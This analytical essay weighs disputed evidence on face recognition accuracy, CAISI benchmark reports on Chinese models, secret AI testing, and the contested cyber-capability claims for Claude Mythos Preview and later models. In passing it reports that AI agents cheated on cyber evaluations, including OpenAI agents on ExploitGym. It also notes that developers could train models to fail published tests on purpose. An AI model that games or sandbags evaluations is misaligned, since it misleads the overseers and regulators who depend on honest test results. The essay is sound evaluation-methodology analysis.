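At a passport gate, a face recognition system that accepts similarity scores of 60 or more would let through one impostor in 1,000 and send two honest travellers in 1,000 to an officer. Raising the threshold to 80 would stop almost all the impostors but send ten times as many honest travellers to the officer. A vendor could advertise the false match rate at 80 alongside the miss rate at 60, although no single threshold gives both. NIST prevents this by setting each algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall false match rate, then comparing how often the algorithms miss true matches.

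In a large search, even a strict threshold produces false matches. If the police search a database of 1.6 million mugshots for someone who isn't in it, they can expect about 16 false matches at a threshold of 80 and about 1,600 at 60. These figures assume that the software compares the person's photograph with each mugshot separately. Some algorithms search in other ways, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* points out, so NIST has to test searches directly.

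### Demographic differences in 2019 and since

In December 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reproduces its findings on one-to-many searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. False matches were more common for African American women, and NIST warned that such errors could lead to false accusations. But some algorithms did not have this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. A police force could therefore have avoided much of the disparity by choosing a better product, but a study of one vendor could not have shown this.

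The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell facial recognition technology, stresses how low the error rates were. Its paper *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with false match rates of 0.1% for black women, 0.025% for black men and 0.01% for white men. These rates might be acceptable for unlocking a door, but a search compares one face with many others, so it can produce many false matches. Among 100,000 photographs of people from the same group as the suspect, the algorithm would make about 100 false matches for a black woman and 10 for a white man.

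The 2019 figures no longer describe the products on sale. Grother compares how algorithms handled two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. This single pair is only an illustration and doesn't show whether the gaps between groups have narrowed.

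NIST now publishes how much the false match rate of each one-to-one face recognition algorithm varies between demographic groups. In a table dated 5 March 2025, it sets each algorithm's threshold to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures the rate separately by sex, age group and region of birth. It compares only people who share all three characteristics, since they are more likely to look alike. An algorithm with 1 false match per 100,000 in its best group and 20 in its worst would have a worst-to-best ratio of 20. A regulator can compare such figures with a vendor's claim to be free of bias, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in its case against IntelliVision.

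Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the leaders in NIST's accuracy rankings were largely the same in March 2026 as in January, apart from a strong new algorithm from the developer ROC. Vendors advertise good results. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved top performance in the one-to-many test. A buyer can look up the scores of IDEMIA and its rivals, but should check which type of image and which threshold the claim refers to.

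### What the photographs leave out

A shop that buys the face recognition algorithm that does best in NIST's tests may still get poor results. NIST measures false matches by demographic group on high-quality portraits taken from the front. It measures missed matches by comparing similar portraits with medium-quality photographs from airports. A shop's camera may hang from the ceiling, and customers have no reason to look at it.

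Bad photography can also create differences between groups. Underexposed pictures raise the miss rate for dark-skinned people, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height raises it for very tall or short people. The shop could reduce these misses with better lighting and camera positions, but false match rates differ between groups even with perfect photographs. NIST suggests that these differences can arise when the data used to train an algorithm contain too few people from a group.

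NIST has also tested face recognition on video, which is closer to what a security camera records. But a laboratory test can't show what threshold the shop will choose or whether a guard will treat a possible match as proof. The tested algorithm may also differ from the one on sale. The Security Industry Association notes that NIST accepts any algorithm and that many entries are in early development. The shop should ask for the NIST results for the exact version it is buying, then test that version on its own cameras.

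### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI also runs similar benchmarks on many models, keeps some of the questions secret and publishes the scores of named models. But it chooses which models to report on, and its recent reports have been about Chinese ones. GovConExec's *NIST Review* describes CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, which compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

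For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields. It committed itself to the set before seeing the results and ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommended. These are some of the scores:

| Benchmark | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
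| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. If a model's ability is *θ* and a task's difficulty is *δ*, the chance of success is:

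1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

V4 was about two months behind the American models by DeepSeek's own figures, and eight months behind by CAISI's. Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, but was well behind on PortBench and the hacking tasks. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for well-known public tests, or CAISI's tests may happen to favour skills that American developers emphasise. Outsiders can't fully settle this because they can't inspect PortBench. The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's decision to give all five fields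 equal weight.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the developer's claims next to CAISI's results, a format other agencies could copy. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench the model scored 42%, well below the older Opus 4.6. The report also covers areas where Z.ai had published no results. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known attack meant to take control of it while it worked as an agent. However, it never refused when asked to develop ways of exploiting software flaws, and attempted all ten such tasks.

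### Whether CAISI has its own interest

The US government has since renamed CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the agency's duties under the new name, including assessing "adversary" systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) An agency with that job could gain from making Chinese models look weak or unsafe, because buyers might then choose American ones, or from making them look strong, if that brought it a larger budget.

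The reports contain some evidence that CAISI does not simply favour American models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. It also gave GLM-5.2 a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the model's scores would have been 5–10% lower. Any bias is more likely to affect which models CAISI writes about and what it tests them for. CAISI has reported how easily GLM-5.2 answers dangerous questions, for example, but has not published a report devoted to an American model.

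Others suspect that CAISI is too close to the American companies. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI isn't independent of developers, because it depends on voluntary agreements with them and describes itself as industry's main contact in government. This criticism applies less to its tests of Chinese models, since CAISI downloaded DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them without needing the developers' permission.

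### What CAISI has published since June 2026

News reports have suggested that CAISI stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reported pause on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November, an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

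CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July. Six days later it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK AI Security Institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's website also lists new guidance on testing and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

No evaluation devoted to an American model has appeared since June. The Kimi K3 report includes American models only for comparison, and in places doesn't name them, referring only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The order to pause may have covered only models that American companies submitted for review, or officials may have made exceptions for Chinese ones. The public record doesn't show which. The DeepSeek reports had also used American models only for comparison, so the gap began before June. The UK institute, by contrast,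 published cybersecurity results for two new OpenAI models in December.

CAISI has also become less separate from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior officials would move there, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press adds that the centre has no permanent leader and that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a result, but an agency abroad that relies on CAISI's work should still check who approved each report.

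### The dispute over secret tests

The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is part of a voluntary testing framework, which the White House has also kept secret. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, some of this secrecy may be unavoidable, because a published hacking test could help attackers. Publishing the test could also help developers hide what a model can do. If a high score led to extra restrictions, a developer might train a model to fail the published tasks while it remained just as good at similar ones.

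Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, while the joint report on Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 24%. The difference is small and may come from a change in the set-up, but readers can ask about it because both figures are public, whereas hardly anyone could notice it if both were classified.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has criticised the framework on similar grounds. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that the purpose of an official evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody can see the criteria, people may suspect that a company's result depended on its political connections. Londoño accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay classified, but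 sees no justification for hiding basic information such as which models the framework covers and what criteria it applies.

The argument for publishing the list of criteria is strong, because the list would tell an attacker very little. Publishing an exact pass mark is riskier, because a developer could aim just below it. Londoño goes too far in also claiming that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. Even if secret testing did nothing for public trust, it could still find a dangerous ability in time for the developer to add safeguards.

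Taylor, who established CAISI, wants the agency to publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the classified process. He would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace the origin of AI-generated material, because NIST already works with outside groups on these subjects. Federal buyers could then require vendors to show what they had tested on the public tier, how they tested it and how uncertain the results were. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995.

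Taylor answers the security objection by pointing out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them partly because anyone can look for flaws. The comparison works better for methods than for questions. A public encryption algorithm stays secure because each user has a secret key, whereas a benchmark loses much of its value once developers have the answers. Some questions about biology would also be dangerous to publish. (Taylor's company develops AI meant to produce trusted results, so it might gain from rules that reward verification.)

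On 3 August, five Democratic senators called for a public framework and an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. Separately, the administration declined to give key documents to Protect Democracy despite an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Public methods with hidden questions

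NIST publishes how it scores face recognition systems but doesn't let developers see the test images. In July 2026 it began to apply the same approach to other kinds of AI through the AI Technology Evaluation, in which some participants supply private data and a task, and others supply models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

A group of hospitals could propose a set of patient records, with suitable privacy protection, and learn how well leading models summarise them. They would still have to test finished products separately. The programme is also very new. It started with three tests and results from one model, and developers don't have to take part.

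Test questions are harder to keep secret when the developer won't hand over its model. If the tester sends them through the company's servers, the company can record them, and the next test will need new ones. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe Google DeepMind's attempt to solve this with secure enclaves. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts. The enclaves kept the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the testers.

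The pilot used a small model from 2025. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so a regulator would want outside security experts to check the set-up. OpenMined, which makes the software, also has an interest in its success. CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study this kind of testing.

Running a test in an enclave doesn't improve its questions. An agency could let a few outside experts inspect them in confidence, and publish each set once it has written a replacement. Researchers could then look for wrong answers and unfair tasks in the old set, and developers who trained on it would gain less than if it were still in use.

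## Weighing results that disagree

DeepSeek V4 was two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. Thomson Reuters measured about 90% accuracy for a legal research tool that Stanford researchers had scored at 42%. A regulator could average such figures, or side with whichever tester has nothing to sell. Neither method works well, because the two sides have often measured different things. It is better to work through the disagreement in a fixed order:

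1. Check that the results concern the same version, task and conditions. If the vendor tested its record summariser on typed notes and the hospital tested it on scanned handwriting, both may be right.
2. Check who has a stake in each result and how precise it is. The hospital found that 85% of 40 summaries passed, with an interval of about 71% to 93%. If the vendor's 95% came from only 20 records, its interval would be about 76% to 99%, and the two results might not conflict at all.
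3. Ask what each result would look like if the claim were false. Suppose the vendor reports that doctors have stopped complaining about the summaries. They would also stop if they no longer read them, so this is weak evidence of accuracy.
4. State a level of confidence for each part of the claim. The hospital might be confident about typed notes, doubtful about handwriting, and have no idea whether the product saves time.

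Asking what results to expect if a claim were false also stops a regulator from judging evidence by its volume. Ten results that would have come out the same whether or not the claim was true are not evidence for or against it.

### The GRADE system

Medical researchers have a well-established method for the last step, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). The World Health Organization and many other bodies use it to write treatment guidelines. Reviewers rate all the studies on a question together, with a separate rating for each outcome. For example, they might have high certainty that a drug lowers blood pressure but low certainty that it prevents strokes.

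There are four ratings. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "moderate" that it is probably close. "Low" means the true effect may be substantially different, and "very low" that it probably is. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment, usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, each of which has an equivalent in AI:

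| Reason to lower the rating | Example in medicine | Example in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting | The model had seen the questions, or cheated and nobody checked |
| Inconsistency | Trials disagree and nobody can explain why | Two testers get different scores with the same version and settings |
| Indirectness | The trial enrolled younger patients than the guideline covers | The test used an older version, or a benchmark in place of real work |
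| Imprecision | Few patients | Few tasks or attempts |
| Publication bias | Companies did not publish unfavourable trials | A developer reported only some of its benchmarks |

They can also raise the rating of an observational study, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

An agency that borrowed GRADE for AI would have to change several things, including the starting level of certainty, which should depend on the kind of claim. Randomised trials are the right standard for a claim that a product saves time, but one success that outsiders can verify is enough to show that a system can do something at all. An example is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026.

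GRADE also has no rule for weak elicitation, which can make a capable model fail, so failing a test for a dangerous ability should count as weaker evidence than passing it. Ratings would also need an expiry date, because a model, unlike a drug, can change within months. Finally, GRADE has no separate category for conflicts of interest, which reviewers consider mainly as a possible source of bias. Reviewers of AI evidence would benefit from adding one, because companies often test their own systems.

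The ratings still depend on judgment, so two panels can reach different ratings from the same studies. But each panel has to write down why it lowered a rating, so readers can see where the panels disagree.

### Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected organisations. Under Project Glasswing, partners received up to $100 million in free use of the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The announcement alarmed many people, and Executive Order 14409 followed.

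Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It added that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes both statements and argues that the model was an ordinary step forward. Anthropic had made similar claims about the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which it credited with finding more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport considers a solid but incremental gain. The gain can look more impressive when measured by the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

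Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, but a reputation for having built something too powerful to release could attract customers and investors. These mixed interests don't settle whether its claims were true.

The claims also combine two skills: finding unreported flaws in software, and exploiting known flaws by turning them into working attacks. A model could improve a lot at one and little at the other. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview came from people citing evidence about one skill to settle a question about the other.

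### AISI's first tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

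AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI estimates that its 32-step range, The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

A model without the ability would be very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck, so even three completions are strong evidence that Mythos Preview could do it. The main alternative explanation is cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a regulator should ask who read the transcripts of the successful runs. The seven failures are weaker evidence because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when the model's performance was still improving.

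The range was also much easier than a well-run company's network. The model started with access to the range, there were no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, took this as a sign that the model fell short of the "doomsday scenario" that Anthropic had implied. But AISI had not tested the model against good defences, so its conclusion is not evidence that the model would fail against them.

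Quinn also mentions that Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

### Two versions under one name

In May, AISI reported better results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By then AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are the results on The Last Ones:

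| Model | Full completions | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |

All three intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, overlap, which shows that ten attempts are too few to tell whether the models were equally good. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally able, their nine successes would still have split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further reason to think it was better.

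Before the newer results came out, GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) compared its 2 completions with Mythos Preview's 3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert-level tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. (AISI's first report had put Mythos Preview at 73%, a reminder that a gap of a few points means little.)

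Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which reviewed the public evidence in June, traces the confusion to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity tasks. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version on 7 April, and Anthropic's announcement was about that one. People who saw no difference between the two companies' models were right about the early version, which was the one they had read about.

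### Exploiting known flaws

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, meaning the trend would have reached its score 7 months later. The 90% interval ran from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

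If the claim of a leap in exploitation had been false, Mythos Preview should have landed near the trend line, but even the low end of its interval is 3 months above it. The size of its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain, because the two models' intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months. Several older benchmarks also couldn't separate the models because both scored close to the maximum, but newer, harder ones showed a large gap.

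The index depends partly on company figures. One of the four sources that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 100%. Another was ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat on in July. The other two were AISI's ranges and ExploitBench. Mistakes or cheating in one source would not easily explain a jump in all four.

Newport cites a researcher who pointed out that Anthropic's attack on the Firefox browser, one of its best-known demonstrations, worked only with some common security features switched off. ExploitBench helps answer this objection because it leaves the standard protections on, and Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models there too. In July, AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen since it began testing.

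### Finding new flaws

The evidence on discovery is harder to interpret, partly because leading models had nearly mastered every public benchmark Epoch AI found for it. Epoch instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had disclosed. The number was about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May.

This is weaker evidence for Anthropic than it seems, because Glasswing partners could have found more flaws even if Mythos Preview had been no better than older models. They suddenly had up to $100 million of free computing to spend on the search. If an older model found one serious flaw for every $1,000, a company that raised its spending from $1,000 to $3,600 would find about 3.6 times as many with the same model. (The prices are invented, and real searches yield less as the easy flaws run out.) A fair test would give both models the same code and budget, and have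 people check the findings without knowing which model produced them.

Partners praised Mythos Preview, though they had received it free. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but those models included OpenAI's, so this is weak evidence that Mythos Preview in particular was better.

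Two cases seem to count against a leap in capability. The first is curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw there, along with four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. But other AI scanners had already checked the code, and even an excellent tool will find little if few flaws remain. The result is what one would expect if earlier tools were already very good, which is how Epoch AI reads it. It doesn't show how Mythos Preview would do on unchecked code.

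In the other case, AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Newport relays that all eight models it tried identified one in the operating system FreeBSD. A reader's comment under Newport's article quotes AISLE's caveat that the testers gave the models the relevant piece of code directly, often with a hint, so the results were an upper bound on what the models could do alone. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large codebase. AISLE argues that good software around a model can narrow down where to look, which may be true, but its experiment did not test that. A regulator would also want to know how often the small models reported flaws in sound code.

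Newport lists a similar finding from the head of Hugging Face as separate support, but according to the same comment, he was only repeating AISLE's experiment. A regulator who counted both would have given one small study double weight.

Anthropic's figure of "thousands" has a weakness too. Quinn cites an analysis by Tom's Hardware, which found that Anthropic had extrapolated it from fewer than 200 reports that people had reviewed by hand. Extrapolating from a sample of about that size can be reasonable. If reviewers had confirmed 180 of 200 randomly chosen reports, the true share would probably lie between 85% and 93%, which would be precise enough for most purposes. The figure's reliability depends on whether the sample was random and the reviewers were independent.

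Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still save people a lot of work, but four of the five findings at curl were false alarms, which counts somewhat against that conclusion.

### Confidence in each part of the claim

With the evidence available in mid-June 2026, a regulator using an adapted version of GRADE might have rated the claims like this:

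| Claim about Mythos Preview | Confidence | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can attack a small, undefended network without help | High | 9 full completions in 20 attempts across both versions, in an outside test |
| It is much better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws | High, but moderate for the size of the gain | Jumps on several separate benchmarks; a wide interval |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Moderate that there are many, low for the total | Disclosures rose sharply, but the total is an extrapolation |
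| It finds more flaws than earlier models for the same money | Low | No comparison with equal budgets |
| It surpasses all but the most skilled people | Low | Praise from partners, but no direct comparison with people |
| It can attack a well-defended network | Very low | Nobody outside Anthropic had published a test |

Others might rate some of these one level higher or lower. "Very low" in the last row means that the regulator doesn't know, so no one should find that rating reassuring. The table also shows why "Is Mythos hype?" was a poor question, since Anthropic was largely right about exploitation, but Newport had good reason to doubt that discovery had improved sharply.

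### AISI's hardened network

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and it built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest so far, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, who also gives the typical times and costs:

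| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The "five hours" in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI's staff spent five months building the network, but some news stories contrasted the two figures as if people had needed five months to attack it. It is reasonable to leave GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run out of the count because it stopped due to an unrelated technical fault. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

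These results answer three doubts from April. The model tested then could have only followed a route the testers had laid, but Zero Energy had no such route. The April network may have been weakly protected, whereas Zero Energy followed many standard defensive practices. Mythos Preview had also failed more often than it succeeded, while 12 successes in 12 runs give an interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate. However, the new results are for OpenAI's models. AISI has not reported a test of Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so the December results can't show that Anthropic's claims were true in April.

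A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as an intruder who already had a foothold. The results are therefore poor evidence on whether the Astra models can break in from outside, because they might have looked the same even if the models could not. The error matters less for a comparison with The Last Ones, where models also start inside the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

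Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching for intruders, so AISI's main caveat from April still applies. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and with its cyber safeguards off. Those are the right conditions for judging OpenAI's statement that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the results support that statement, but they don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product.

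Another outside test bears on the question about discovery that Mythos Preview left open. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" tier. If both models had the same budget, this is the kind of comparison that was missing in June. The difficulty labels are a little suspect, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

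Reports of real attacks can't yet make up for the missing security team. In early November, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that companies were finding and fixing flaws at a record rate but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen AI-driven attacks increase since September. The two reports are compatible despite their apparent conflict, because the attackers in the second used weaknesses that were already well known. Many relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access, so their success is weak evidence about what the strongest models could do against an alert security team.

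## Making rules while the evidence is disputed

In April 2026 nobody outside Anthropic had published a test of whether a frontier model could break into a well-defended network. By December the UK AI Security Institute had a partial answer, but only for two OpenAI models. A government considering rules on AI hacking could have made them in April with very little evidence, or waited eight months for part of the answer.

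An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report called this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capability may leave people exposed to a danger the government can no longer reduce.

### Two answers to the dilemma

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and colleagues want rules to rest on credible evidence, and governments to use rules to get more of it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count simulations, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They advise policymakers to concentrate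 on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper and two colleagues, accepts that evidence is indispensable but warns against demanding too much of it before acting. Companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for it before making rules may never see it. The published evidence is also lopsided. A model's openly offensive statements, for instance, are easier to measure than its subtler biases. And there is no record of a new kind of failure before it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth.

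The paper's solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and his colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They consider it a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules can reduce the ignorance. They list 15 that would do so:

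- Governments set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register their most advanced models and document nine things: each model's basic features and intended uses, their own risk assessments, an outsider's risk assessment, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing use, shutdown procedures, and serious incidents.
- Authorities see these documents in full, the public sees redacted versions, and courts can compare a developer's documents with its competitors'.
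- Developers label AI-generated content.
- The law protects whistleblowers.

In February 2025, the paper credited the European Union with nine of the 15 in full and the United States with one, a government institute. None of the seven jurisdictions it examined let courts make the comparison.

The two groups agree on more than they dispute. Both want disclosure, outside assessment, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and they differ mainly in emphasis. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 others wrote that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and his colleagues fear that others will use such arguments to stall any action. They also object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report. Those ties are a reason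 to check the report's reasoning carefully, though its call for AI companies to disclose more than they do now does not obviously benefit them.

The *Pitfalls* argument is weakest on cost. The paper calls the harm from some unneeded paperwork "practically negligible" and notes that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what it proposes, but that is less reassuring for a start-up. The documents are also useful as evidence only if someone competent reads them, and few agencies have the staff to do this.

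### Lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels

Both groups draw on the histories of tobacco and oil. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public the companies stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Oil companies behaved similarly. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

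Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need independent checks as well as disclosure, because the tobacco companies distorted even evidence that was already public. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* draws the lesson that an industry can use calls for more research to delay regulation. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

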